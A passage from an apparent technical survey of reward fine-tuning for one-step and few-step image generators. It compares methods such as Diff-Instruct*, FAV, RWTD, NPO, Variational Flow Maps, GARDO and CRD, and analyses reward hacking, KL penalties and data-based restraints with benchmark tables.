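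Both methods used ImageReward for training. The table shows the strongest reported settings on 1,000 prompts from the COCO image collection. PixArt-α is a text-to-image diffusion model with 0.6 billion parameters. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Model | Steps | ImageReward | Aesthetic | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | 25 | 0.22 | 5.32 | 31.13 |
| One-step, Diff-Instruct++ | 1 | 0.82 | 5.78 | 30.30 |
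| One-step, Diff-Instruct\* | 1 | 0.94 | 5.83 | 30.49 |
| PixArt-α | 25 | 0.82 | 6.01 | 31.20 |
| One-step, Diff-Instruct++ | 1 | 1.24 | 6.19 | 30.80 |
| One-step, Diff-Instruct\* | 1 | 1.31 | 6.30 | 30.84 |

The one-step models outscored the diffusion models used to regularize them, except on prompt agreement. Most of the gain came from the reward, since the SD1.5 version of Diff-Instruct\* scored only 0.34 on ImageReward when trained without the reward.

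With PixArt-α, raising the reward weight from 1 to 10 increased ImageReward from 0.98 to 1.31 but lowered HPSv2 from 28.70 to 28.48. Strong rewards in Diff-Instruct++ also made the images more colourful and painting-like. Both methods still produced malformed hands and wrong object counts.

Training the PixArt-α version of Diff-Instruct\* from scratch took less than 30 hours on eight H100 GPUs. It used about 10 million prompts taken from captions of real images, but not the images themselves.

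### Moving samples towards the target

FAV, the method of Lee and colleagues, does without a diffusion model and compares samples directly. It uses Stein variational gradient descent, a technique that moves a group of samples towards a target distribution. The movement of each sample combines three influences:

- a pull towards nearby reference samples, which comes from the kernel density estimate;
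- a push in the direction that raises the reward;
- a push away from other generated samples, which preserves variety.

The program calculates where each sample should move and trains the generator to produce the moved sample from the same noise. For images, it does this in the feature space of the reward model's image encoder, because distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of visual similarity.

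In the image experiments, each update used 16 generated images and 16 reference images per class or prompt. The reference images came from the pretrained generator, so alignment used no real images. In the robot-control experiments, the reference was a dataset of recorded actions, which made the same loss data-dependent. FAV averaged 54 points over 56 robot-control tasks, compared with 48 for the best earlier method.

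Lee and colleagues compared FAV with DRaFT at similar levels of the training reward, an aesthetic score. They measured diversity as the average difference between images in a perceptual model's features. StyleGAN-XL is a generative adversarial network, and iMeanFlow is an improved MeanFlow model that took four steps.

| Generator | Training | Aesthetic (reward) | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
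| StyleGAN-XL | None | 4.61 | 25.28 | 0.81 |
| | DRaFT | 5.68 | 24.74 | 0.67 |
| | FAV | 5.69 | 25.14 | 0.70 |
| iMeanFlow | None | 4.80 | 26.14 | 0.83 |
| | DRaFT | 6.58 | 25.00 | 0.55 |
| | FAV | 6.61 | 26.01 | 0.75 |

FAV preserved much more of iMeanFlow's quality and variety than DRaFT did, though it still lost some variety. The advantage was smaller for StyleGAN-XL. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that estimating a density in hundreds of dimensions from only sixteen reference images introduces error.

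Standard FAV needs a reward gradient. A black-box version, FAV-B, estimates this gradient by shifting each sample slightly in random directions and comparing the rewards. FAV-B learned more slowly than standard FAV on the aesthetic score but beat Flow-GRPO in the same training time.

Wang, Cheng and Ying (2026), in *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation*, avoid gradients of the reward altogether. For each prompt, their method (RWTD) works as follows:

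1. Generate images with the current generator and with the frozen original.
2. Weight the images in each group by exp(r/τ). Scale the weights so that the original generator's images have a total weight of ρ and the current generator's have 1 − ρ.
3. Find the cheapest way to move the current images, which start with equal weights, onto this weighted target. The cost is the squared distance between image features.
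4. Train the generator to move each image part of the way towards its destination.

The transport plan in step 3 tends to send each image to a similar but better one. When Wang and colleagues assigned destinations at random with the same weights, PickScore fell from 23.02 to 22.70, slightly below the base model.

At ρ = 1, the target is the usual tilt of the original generator. At ρ = 0, the tilts accumulate, as in repeated selection of the model's own best samples. Between these extremes, in the ideal case, the process settles at a distribution proportional to

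p(x) · exp(r(x)/τ) / (1 − λ · exp(r(x)/τ))

where λ depends on ρ. In the three-image example at temperature 1, ρ = 0.15 gives image C a share of about 90%, compared with 42% at ρ = 1. Images A and B keep about 5% each. The original generator therefore prevents a complete collapse, but a small ρ tilts the model far more strongly than the temperature alone suggests.

Wang and colleagues used this value of ρ to train SANA-Sprint, a one-step text-to-image generator with 1.6 billion parameters, directly on GenEval's automatic checks. Its overall score rose from 0.73 to 0.80, while training with ρ = 1 levelled off near 0.77. Accuracy on spatial positions improved from 0.54 to 0.73, but counting accuracy only from 0.59 to 0.61. FAV-B left the overall score at 0.73.

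They also trained the same generator on HPSv2 and measured scores that the training had not used.

| Training | HPSv2 (reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.31 | 22.75 | 1.148 | 0.2753 | 0.73 |
| RWTD | 32.45 | 23.04 | 1.358 | 0.2761 | 0.75 |
| FAV | 35.74 | 22.93 | 1.322 | 0.2718 | 0.72 |
| DRaFT | 37.02 | 22.76 | 1.312 | 0.2573 | 0.62 |

DRaFT and FAV beat RWTD on an aesthetic score, with 7.25 and 6.95 to its 6.80, but RWTD did best on the other four scores in the table. DRaFT's HPSv2 gain was about three times as large as RWTD's, so the comparison doesn't show how DRaFT would have done if its training had stopped earlier, when it reached the same reward as RWTD.

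### Changing only the noise

A one-step generator always makes the same image from the same noise, so changing the distribution of the noise also changes the distribution of the images. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, use this to align a generator without changing its weights. They tilt the noise instead:

q*(z) ∝ N(z; 0, I) · exp(r(f(z))/τ)

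Sending this noise through the frozen generator f produces exactly the tilted distribution of images. In the three-image example at temperature 1, the share of noise samples that f maps to image C rises from 5% to the correct 42%.

Noise Policy Optimization (NPO) trains a small flow model, the noise policy, to produce the tilted noise. The policy generates noise samples, the generator turns them into images, and the reward function scores the images. Training then adds more noise to each sample and updates the policy to recover the original sample, with a positive weight if its reward was above average and a negative weight if it was below. This resembles Reinforce Adjoint Matching, but works on the generator's input. A second loss term keeps the policy close to ordinary noise. NPO does not need the reward's gradient and uses no real images in training.

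On SD-Turbo, a one-step generator, with an aesthetic reward, NPO came close to methods that search for good noise separately for each image.

| Method | Aesthetic | Generator runs | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 6.09 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Best of 32 | 6.57 | 32 | 2.51 |
| ReNO (search with reward gradients) | 6.52 | 13 | 2.42 |
| NPO | 6.46 | 1 | 0.15 |

The times exclude training. Generating an image takes 2.6 times as long as with the original generator because the policy takes several steps.

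Shin and colleagues also compared NPO with methods that change the generator's weights. In one-step generation, Flow-GRPO and FAV-B made little or no progress. With four steps, Flow-GRPO raised the reward, but its outputs lost much of their variety and agreement with the prompt, while NPO preserved more of both. The difference was largest in protein design, where the reward favored varied structures. After Flow-GRPO training, none of the generated protein backbones passed a test of whether an amino-acid sequence could plausibly form them. NPO achieved a higher reward, and a much larger share of its backbones remained usable.

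The frozen generator also limits what NPO can achieve. If almost no noise inputs produce a correctly spelled sign, the policy has almost none to find. Shin and colleagues point out that this limit applies to every method that targets the tilted base distribution, but a trainable generator can exceed it in practice.

### Learning the noise and the generator together

*Variational Flow Maps* (Mammadov, Takao and colleagues, 2026) also learns which noise to use, but trains the generator at the same time, with real images. Its main application is inverse problems. A second network, the noise adapter, takes the measurement y and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of the noise. Drawing z from this normal distribution and running the generator once gives a reconstruction f(z). Drawing z again gives another possible reconstruction.

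Training starts with a real image x, simulates its measurement y, and draws z from the adapter. The loss has three terms:

‖x − f(z)‖² / (2δ²) + ‖y − A(f(z))‖² / (2σ²) + KL(adapter's noise ‖ ordinary noise)

The data term penalizes differences between the generator's output and the real image, with δ setting how much error to allow. The observation term penalizes differences between the reconstruction and the measurement. The KL term keeps the adapter's noise close to the standard normal distribution and stops the adapter from collapsing onto one point.

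The loss is derived by comparing two ways to jointly produce an image, a measurement and a noise vector. One starts with a real image, simulates the measurement and uses the adapter to produce the noise. The other starts with ordinary noise, generates an image and measures it. Up to constants, the sum of the three terms is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions.

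The implementation makes three changes:

- It replaces the squared error in the data term with the MeanFlow loss on the pair (x, z), which also trains the shorter jumps.
- The observation term uses a slowly updated copy of the generator. That term therefore trains only the adapter, and the generator learns from the data term.
- In the ImageNet experiments, half of the data-term samples use ordinary noise, so that the generator still works without a measurement.

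### Why joint training helps

The adapter samples each coordinate of the noise independently, which may not suit the generator. Suppose x has two independent N(0, 1) coordinates, and we measure the first with error variance 1. The posterior variances are then 1/2 and 1. If each noise coordinate controls one coordinate of x, the adapter can represent this posterior exactly.

Rotating the noise by 45 degrees before it enters the generator doesn't change the distribution the generator produces from ordinary noise, so pretraining doesn't favor either version. But the correct noise for a given measurement now has correlated coordinates. An adapter trained on the observation and KL terms can't represent this correlation, and it gives both coordinates of x a variance of 2/3. Joint training can undo the rotation.

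Mammadov and colleagues state a stronger result for normal distributions and linear measurements. In their proposition, training the generator first and the adapter afterwards almost surely gives the wrong posterior mean, while joint training recovers the mean exactly for every measurement. They explain the difference by the same kind of rotation, which is random under separate training, whereas joint training aligns the noise coordinates with the posterior.

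The exact claim about the mean seems to need conditions that the proposition doesn't list. In the two-coordinate example, the rotated generator gives the wrong spread but the correct mean. In the one-number example with δ = 1, minimising all three terms together makes the generator's range too narrow and gives a mean of 0.83 instead of 1. The error disappears only when δ is very large or very small.

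A small experiment gives more direct support for joint training. The data filled alternate squares of a checkerboard, and the measurement gave only the horizontal position, which left two possible squares. With a frozen generator, the adapter failed to represent both squares. Training the generator without the data term produced samples in both squares but also many outside them. With all three terms, the samples covered both squares and mostly stayed inside them.

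### Results on ImageNet

For the image experiments, Mammadov and colleagues added a 10-million-parameter adapter to a 130-million-parameter flow model and trained both for 100 passes over ImageNet on eight GPUs. The finished model handled six kinds of measurement. DEFT, by comparison, trained a separate correction for each kind of task on 1,000 images. Some of the extra data and computing went into converting an ordinary flow model into a one-step generator.

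The table gives FID followed by PSNR for five tasks. DPS used the same starting model with 250 sampling steps. The frozen generator column gives results from training only the adapter.

| Task | DPS | Frozen generator | Variational Flow Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a box | 62.9 / 22.80 | 136.1 / 19.41 | 33.3 / 21.98 |
| Filling in random pixels | 55.8 / 26.01 | 126.5 / 21.07 | 51.4 / 23.59 |
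| 4× super-resolution | 68.7 / 23.91 | 148.5 / 20.61 | 47.6 / 22.69 |
| Gaussian deblurring | 83.1 / 23.21 | 172.7 / 20.02 | 51.1 / 21.74 |
| Motion deblurring | 103.4 / 22.17 | 214.3 / 18.30 | 60.3 / 18.72 |

Variational Flow Maps produced the most realistic images on every task, while DPS was more accurate pixel by pixel. Five other guidance methods had similar strengths and weaknesses to DPS. The largest difference was in speed. Variational Flow Maps took less than 0.03 seconds per image, and DPS took more than 7.

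Averaging ten reconstructions raised PSNR by 0.7 to 2.2 dB, enough to overtake DPS on super-resolution and Gaussian deblurring. Averaging ten exact posterior samples should raise it by about 2.6 dB, because the expected squared error falls from twice the posterior variance to 1.1 times it. The smaller gains suggest that the samples vary too little or share an error. On a score that rewards both accuracy and realistic spread, the method still beat all the guidance methods in seven of ten comparisons.

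Training for inverse problems made the generator somewhat worse at producing images without a measurement. Its one-step FID was 10.8, compared with 6.2 for a MeanFlow model of the same size, though that model had trained for longer.

### Reward fine-tuning with ImageNet photographs

Mammadov and colleagues align a generator with a reward by replacing the observation term with −λ · r(f(z), c), where c is a class label and λ sets the strength of the reward. The adapter now turns the label into a noise distribution. They started with a larger pretrained flow map and used HPSv2 to score how well each image matched a prompt for a high-quality photograph of its class.

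Training took six hours and 10,000 updates of 64 images each, about half a pass over ImageNet. HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward scores all increased. Each score is an average over only 64 images, and the evaluation did not measure variety or compare against another alignment method.

The data term in this experiment uses real ImageNet photographs. In inverse problems, each photograph is an exact posterior sample for the measurement simulated from it, but a typical photograph of a goldfish is not a sample from the distribution of goldfish pictures tilted by HPSv2. The data term therefore pulls the generator towards ordinary photographs while the reward pulls it away. Mammadov and colleagues describe the tilted data distribution as the optimum, but because of this conflict the result probably lies somewhere between that distribution and the distribution of ordinary photographs.

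Without the photographs, almost nothing would restrain the generator. The KL term applies only to the noise, so it is zero whenever the adapter outputs ordinary noise, even if the generator turns all of that noise into a single high-scoring image. In the inverse problems, the slowly updated copy protects the generator from the observation term. Reward fine-tuning removes that protection because the generator has to learn from the reward. Mammadov and colleagues did not test reward fine-tuning without the data term, so the closest evidence is the checkerboard experiment, where samples left the correct squares.

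The data loss also limits how well the alignment carries over to multi-step generation. The reward acts on the one-step jump, while the data loss keeps the shorter jumps close to ordinary ImageNet images. When the fine-tuned model takes several steps, its images drift back towards the original distribution and score lower. Mammadov and colleagues suggest computing the reward after a short sequence of jumps instead.

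NPO needs no photographs because its generator is frozen. Passing two noise distributions through the same fixed generator can't increase the KL divergence between them, so a penalty on the noise also limits how far the images drift. If the generator can change, this guarantee no longer holds, and something else must limit the drift.

| Method | What it trains | What restrains the images | What the reward must provide |
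|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-Instruct++ and Diff-Instruct\* | Generator and assistant | Scores from a diffusion model | Gradient |
| FAV | Generator | Samples from the original generator | Gradient, or an estimate of it |
| RWTD | Generator | Samples from the original generator | Value |
| NPO | Noise policy | The frozen generator | Value |
| Variational Flow Maps | Generator and adapter | Real images | Gradient |

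No published experiment compares Variational Flow Maps with NPO on the same generator and reward. NPO works with rewards that have no gradient, and its flow policy can represent more complicated noise distributions than a normal distribution with independent coordinates. The poor results of the frozen generator on ImageNet therefore don't show that NPO would do equally badly on inverse problems. The adapter in Variational Flow Maps is faster because it needs only one run. The generator in Variational Flow Maps can also learn from photographs to make images that the original generator rarely produced.

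Samples from the original generator could presumably replace the photographs in the data term, as they do in FAV and RWTD. Reward fine-tuning would then require no real data, but the data term would train the generator to reproduce the original's faults.

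## Reward hacking and restraints that need no data

A model trained on a proxy reward needs some restraint, because the images that score highest are often not the best ones. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal definition of this problem. Let R be the true reward, which nobody can compute, and R̃ the proxy. The proxy is hackable if some model that maximises the average of R̃ has a lower average R than the base model.

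This definition describes the end point of unlimited optimisation. A hackable proxy can still improve the images if training stops early or includes a penalty for drift.

### What hacked images look like

Reward hacking is easy to see when the reward is simple. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) used an existing method to make pictures darker, and it returned an almost black image without the white cat in the prompt. When the reward favored small JPEG files, the picture became nearly blank. In *Are we really tilting?* (2026), ordinary guidance with a reward for blueness made FLUX.1-dev produce blue pictures that omitted the requested artist or candles.

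The side effects of learned rewards are less obvious. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* trained Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards. Janus-Pro generates an image as a sequence of tokens instead of by diffusion.

| Reward | What it measures | How the images changed |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Human preference | Vivid, oversaturated colours and less accurate objects |
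| Grounding DINO | Whether a detector finds the requested objects | Simple scenes centred on the objects, with less variety and realism |
| ORM | Whether a vision–language model thinks the image matches the prompt | Similar to Grounding DINO |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both | More balanced, but still oversaturated |

All four also led to structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of generated images, each with one clean image and one with artifacts. ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 68% of pairs, counting ties as half. HPS did so in 53%, which is about chance, and the aesthetic model in only 42%. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in about 70% of pairs, so they usually didn't penalize the artifacts.

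The remedy, ArtifactReward, is an extra reward equal to the probability that the vision–language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether an image contains artifacts. A program improved the wording of the question using about 200 labelled generated images, so the method needs human labels but no photographs. ArtifactReward reached 80% on the pairs. The next table shows GPT-4o's ratings of images from the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro.

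| Training | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| All three | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

With ArtifactReward, images score somewhat lower on aesthetics but much higher on realism. HPS alone made the images less realistic and less faithful than the base model's, which meets the formal definition of reward hacking. In the 1-billion-parameter version, however, all four rewards raised all three ratings, so a weak model can apparently improve overall even while it learns to produce the flaws a reward favors.

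Later work adds a check for each known fault when training larger models. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) penalises garbled text that nobody requested, which a judge can recognise in a single image. To detect gradual drift, the judge compares the new image with the frozen base model's image for the same prompt. Such checks cover only faults already noticed, and each one is another proxy that training may exploit.

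### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

A KL penalty doesn't require anyone to identify the fault in advance. To see how well it works, suppose the base model in the three-image example also produces a broken image once in a million samples, and the proxy mistakenly gives that image a reward of 20. At temperature 1, the tilt multiplies the broken image's probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million, which gives it a weight of about 485, compared with 2.38 for the other three images together.

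| | Image A | Image B | Image C | Broken image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Base model | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Temperature 2 | 51.5% | 30.3% | 16.5% | 1.6% |
| Temperature 1.4 | 21.6% | 15.8% | 13.2% | 49.4% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.5% |

A model that produces only the broken image has a KL divergence of log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 from the base model. The penalty is 13.8 at temperature 1, below the reward of 20, and 27.6 at temperature 2, above it. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of an image's rarity, but the proxy's error has no upper limit.

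Suppose the broken image's true reward is −5 and the other rewards are correct. The average true reward is 0.40 for the base model, 0.72 at temperature 2 and −4.97 at temperature 1. The higher temperature prevents the drop in true reward, but it also weakens the useful part of the alignment. Image C gets 16.5% of the distribution at temperature 2, whereas it would get 42% at temperature 1 if the broken image did not exist.

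The penalty suppresses rare excellent images as much as rare broken ones, and it does nothing about faults that are already common in the base model. Ye and colleagues also object that penalties computed on the model's own samples become unreliable.

These percentages describe the end point, which a real run may never reach. A policy-gradient method could stop before it generates an image this rare. But a method that uses reward gradients can move directly towards such an image, and either kind of method can get there gradually through slightly broken images with slightly higher scores.

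### Is reward hacking inevitable?

In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) argue that better rewards cannot prevent hacking. Their proof is for a model that can represent any distribution and maximises the average reward without a penalty. Moving probability from any image to a higher-scoring one raises the average, so the best model produces only the highest-scoring image for each prompt.

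For the same reason, randomly switching off parts of the reward model, as the DRaFT paper tried, doesn't help. Averaging over the random versions gives another fixed reward, with its own highest-scoring image.

The proof is sound, but Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean that a model produces very few different images. A perfect reward would cause this too. If people prefer C, a model that maximises their average preference produces only C. Under the formal definition, however, nobody can hack a perfect reward, because maximising it maximises the true reward. The proof shows that unrestrained maximisation destroys variety, but quality falls only if the proxy also contains an error.

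The collapse to one image also assumes that a single image has the highest score. Jena and colleagues note that when several images tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is optimal. GenEval and the text-rendering check give full marks to every correct image, so a model could in theory reach the maximum score and still produce varied images. Yet in the GenEval experiments of He and colleagues, GRPO without a penalty reduced diversity from 21.8 to 15.6. The proof doesn't explain this loss, which presumably occurs because nothing in the objective maintains diversity.

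With a KL penalty, the optimum is the tilted distribution, which gives some probability to every image the base model can produce. The right strength for the penalty is hard to choose. Jena and colleagues tried eight strengths with DRaFT, at 32 H100 GPU-hours each. SDXL gave its best-looking images at a strength of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at such values and did best at 0.1.

They also propose a restraint that acts after training. Annealed Importance Guidance mixes the scores of the two models:

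γ(t) · base score + (1 − γ(t)) · fine-tuned score

The base model's weight γ falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the clean image, so the base model determines the layout and the fine-tuned model adds the details. In a study with 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, participants preferred the results to DRaFT's for both diversity and quality. A user can adjust γ without retraining, but most sampling steps need both networks. Object counts and positions don't improve much, because the base model has largely determined them before the fine-tuned model takes over.

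### How researchers detect hacking

To detect reward hacking, researchers usually check whether scores fall on reward models that were not used in training. But the artifact pairs showed that several of these models can miss the same fault.

Scoring images individually also doesn't detect repetition. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that a model can produce nearly the same picture from every noise sample and still get high preference scores. They generate 64 images per prompt and measure how much these differ from each other and from the base model's images. They compare models at the first checkpoint that reaches a given reward, because hacking gets worse as training continues.

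Human voters can catch faults that no reward model covers, but they can't notice that a model repeats itself if they see only one image from each model. Jena and colleagues showed voters nine images from each method side by side.

### Choosing which images to penalise

GARDO uses disagreement between reward models to choose which images to penalize. Each image gets a suspicion score, which is the share of the batch it scores higher than on the training reward, minus its average share on two other models, ImageReward and an aesthetic score. For example, an image that scores higher than 95% of the batch on text rendering but only 15% on the other two gets a suspicion score of 0.80. The KL penalty applies only to the most suspicious images, about 10% of each batch.

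The method makes two other changes to GRPO. It replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold or after a set number of updates. It also multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, so that good images unlike the rest have more influence. It leaves negative advantages unchanged, so being unusual does not help a bad image.

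He and colleagues tested GARDO on SD3.5-M. The ordinary penalty in the table applies to every image, at a quarter of GARDO's strength.

| Task and method | Training reward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| Text, ordinary penalty | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
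| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GenEval, ordinary penalty | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO kept almost all of the training reward and avoided most of the damage. The ordinary penalty still gave the best PickScore and HPSv3 results, and on GenEval, GARDO left both scores slightly below the base model's. Extending the text-rendering run from 600 to 1,400 steps raised the reward to 0.96 but lowered HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51. The moving reference prevents sudden changes, but small changes can still add up.

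GARDO also lets the model go further beyond the base model's abilities. A model trained with GARDO on prompts with one to nine objects drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% without a penalty and 1% for the base model. However, GARDO depends on other reward models. If they share the training reward's blind spot, their scores agree with the training reward, and GARDO doesn't penalize images that exploit the blind spot.

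In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) change the reference in a different way. Their method, CRD, trains on noised copies of the model's own images, as Reinforce Adjoint Matching (RAM) does. For images from the same prompt, CRD fits differences in log-probability to differences in reward, which removes the unknown constant Z.

Methods of this type often train and sample without classifier-free guidance to save time. The base model is much weaker without guidance, so penalising distance from the unguided model pulls the images towards poor quality. CRD instead penalises distance from the guided base model. It also multiplies the penalty by the image's raw reward, which lies between 0 and 1, so a sign with no correct letters gets no penalty and a perfect one gets the full penalty. This lets the model learn quickly at first and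 restrains it more as the reward approaches its maximum.

The results for text rendering on SD3.5-M show how badly an unrestrained model can do on other measures.

| Method | Text rendering | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.59 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 | 20.53 |
| AWM without guidance | 0.97 | −0.64 | 20.82 |
| AWM with guidance | 0.96 | 0.96 | 22.36 |
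| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| CRD | 0.92 | 0.87 | 22.40 |

CRD scores about five points lower than DiffusionNFT on text accuracy but keeps the other scores at the base model's level. These scores don't show that CRD is better than Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty or AWM with guidance, but Zhu and colleagues report that CRD converges much faster than Flow-GRPO and that AWM's guided images look oversaturated. On GenEval, CRD reached 0.93 and was the only method to improve the aesthetic score, from 5.39 to 5.44.

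CRD also uses a second, moving reference to calculate the log-probabilities. When this reference followed the current model too closely, the reward rose faster, but the images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds.

### Flattening the reward

In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to an image's pixels make a classifier give the wrong answer. If a reward depends on such details, its gradient may point towards changes that raise the score without improving the picture. They measure this sensitivity, or sharpness, by how far the reward falls after a small step against its gradient.

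In one DRaFT run with HPSv2 on SD1.5, sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. Many things change together during a single training run, so these correlations don't prove that sharpness causes reward hacking.

Their method trains on the lowest reward in a small neighbourhood of each image. It approximates this minimum with one step against the reward's gradient, and takes a similar step in the generator's weights. If the broken image's reward of 20 dropped to 1 after a small change in its pixels, the flattened reward would be 1, and the image would remain about as rare as before. But if the reward model gives high scores to all oversaturated images, the neighbours of an oversaturated image also score well, so flattening barely lowers its reward.

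The table gives results on SD1.5 with prompts from HPD, a human-preference dataset. AlignProp is another method that trains with reward gradients.

| Training | HPSv2.1 (reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL, flattened | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

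AlignProp alone raised its training reward slightly, but PickScore fell below the base model's. Flattening reversed that fall and raised the training reward further. Since AlignProp alone had barely improved that reward, much of the gain from flattening may come from more effective optimisation. ReFL gained less. On Stable Diffusion 3 with DrawBench prompts, flattening raised its PickScore from 22.38 to 22.51, just above the base model's 22.45.

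Each update needs an extra backward pass to find the step in the weights, and the reward must be differentiable. Kim and Sim support the scores with votes from 17 people, which they describe as too few for definite conclusions. Neither preference scores nor votes on single images would show a loss of variety.

### Rewarding the whole distribution

A KL penalty usually compares the velocities of the trained and base models, which only indirectly controls the images they produce. Passaro and colleagues add a second term that depends on the images themselves. In its simplest form, each image's advantage receives a bonus proportional to

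average distance to the model's other images − average distance to the base model's images

The first part favours images that differ from the rest of the group, and the second keeps them close to what the base model would have made. Because this bonus depends on everything else the model produces, the objective is no longer an average of fixed rewards, so the argument of Jena and colleagues doesn't apply. The program measures distances in the compressed representation that SD3.5-M uses, with eight base-model images per prompt. A second version compares feature statistics, as FID does. A third uses DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity trained to agree with human judgements, and only pushes the images apart.

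All three build on RAM and keep its KL penalty. The comparison below is at a reward of 0.96 on both tasks. Drift is the FID between the trained and base models' images, and diversity is the average DreamSim distance between images for the same prompt.

| Method | GenEval: drift | GenEval: diversity | Text: drift | Text: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| RAM, tuned KL penalty | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
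| With distance bonus | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| With FID-type bonus | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| With DreamSim bonus | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

A stronger KL penalty did not have the same effect on GenEval. RAM reached 0.96 at a penalty strength of 2, but only 0.95 at 3 and 0.94 at 4. The DreamSim bonus recovered only about 40% of the diversity that RAM had lost on GenEval. The DreamSim diversity measurement partly reflects what the bonus trained the model to do, although the evaluation and the bonus used different branches of DreamSim.

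Each training step takes 3% to 9% longer. On text rendering, training with the DreamSim bonus took about as long as RAM to reach 0.96, while the distance bonus took 22% longer and the FID-type bonus 32% longer. Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to the base model also preserves its biases.

### Why restraining the noise is not enough

Some methods leave the generator unchanged and search for a starting noise that gives a high-scoring image. Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) does this with reward gradients and a penalty on implausible noise. Zhai and colleagues show that such a restraint can fail because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image.

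This is consistent with the guarantee for Noise Policy Optimization, where limiting the KL divergence between two noise distributions also limits how far the images drift. That KL penalty discourages choosing one rare noise sample every time, but DNO optimises a single noise vector, which can look ordinary and still produce the one broken image in a million.

MIRA therefore adds a penalty based on the images. The penalty approximates the KL divergence between the original and optimised images by comparing the size of the base model's scores along their sampling paths. The approximation is loose, and its estimates can be negative even though a KL divergence cannot. Zhai and colleagues attribute the negative values to sampling error.

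On 45 animal prompts with SD1.5 and an aesthetic reward, MIRA's images stayed closer to the base model's than DNO's did. Their CMMD from the base model's images, a distance between sets of image features, was 0.063, compared with 0.281 for DNO. In a study with 100 people, MIRA's images won 80.3% of comparisons with DNO's, even though MIRA's had lower aesthetic scores. On SDXL, with HPSv2 as the reward, the win rate was only 55.75%, so the advantage may be smaller for stronger models.

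MIRA also needs a lot of computation per image: the tests used 50 rounds of optimisation with 100 sampling steps each. When Zhai and colleagues gave other search methods the same time, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's aesthetic images to those from best-of-50 selection in 53% of comparisons and to those from DAS in only 38%. When the reward was brightness or darkness, MIRA won at least 73% of comparisons against each method. *Are we really tilting?* uses a restraint that needs less computation, damping the reward's gradient during sampling. On FLUX.1-dev, this reduced hacking at least as well as averaging over eight possible outcomes, with an eighth of the computation per step.

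## Data as a restraint on reward hacking

A penalty that compares the trained model with the base model can't correct faults that the two share. Samples from outside the model can act as the restraint instead. Data-regularized Diffusion Reinforcement Learning (DDRL), published by Ye and colleagues in December 2025, raises the reward of the model's own samples while also training the model on a fixed dataset with the ordinary diffusion loss. The GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues classes it as "data anchoring".

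Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) had already added the diffusion loss to a policy gradient in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* to limit over-optimisation. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 with ImageReward on 1.5 million user prompts, and drew the images for the diffusion loss from 12 million web pictures that had passed an aesthetic filter. The generated images became grainy without the diffusion loss. Training with both the reward and the diffusion loss raised the ImageReward score from 0.17 to 0.85, and human raters ranked the results first among five methods. ReFL scored much higher, at 1.29, but ranked fourth.

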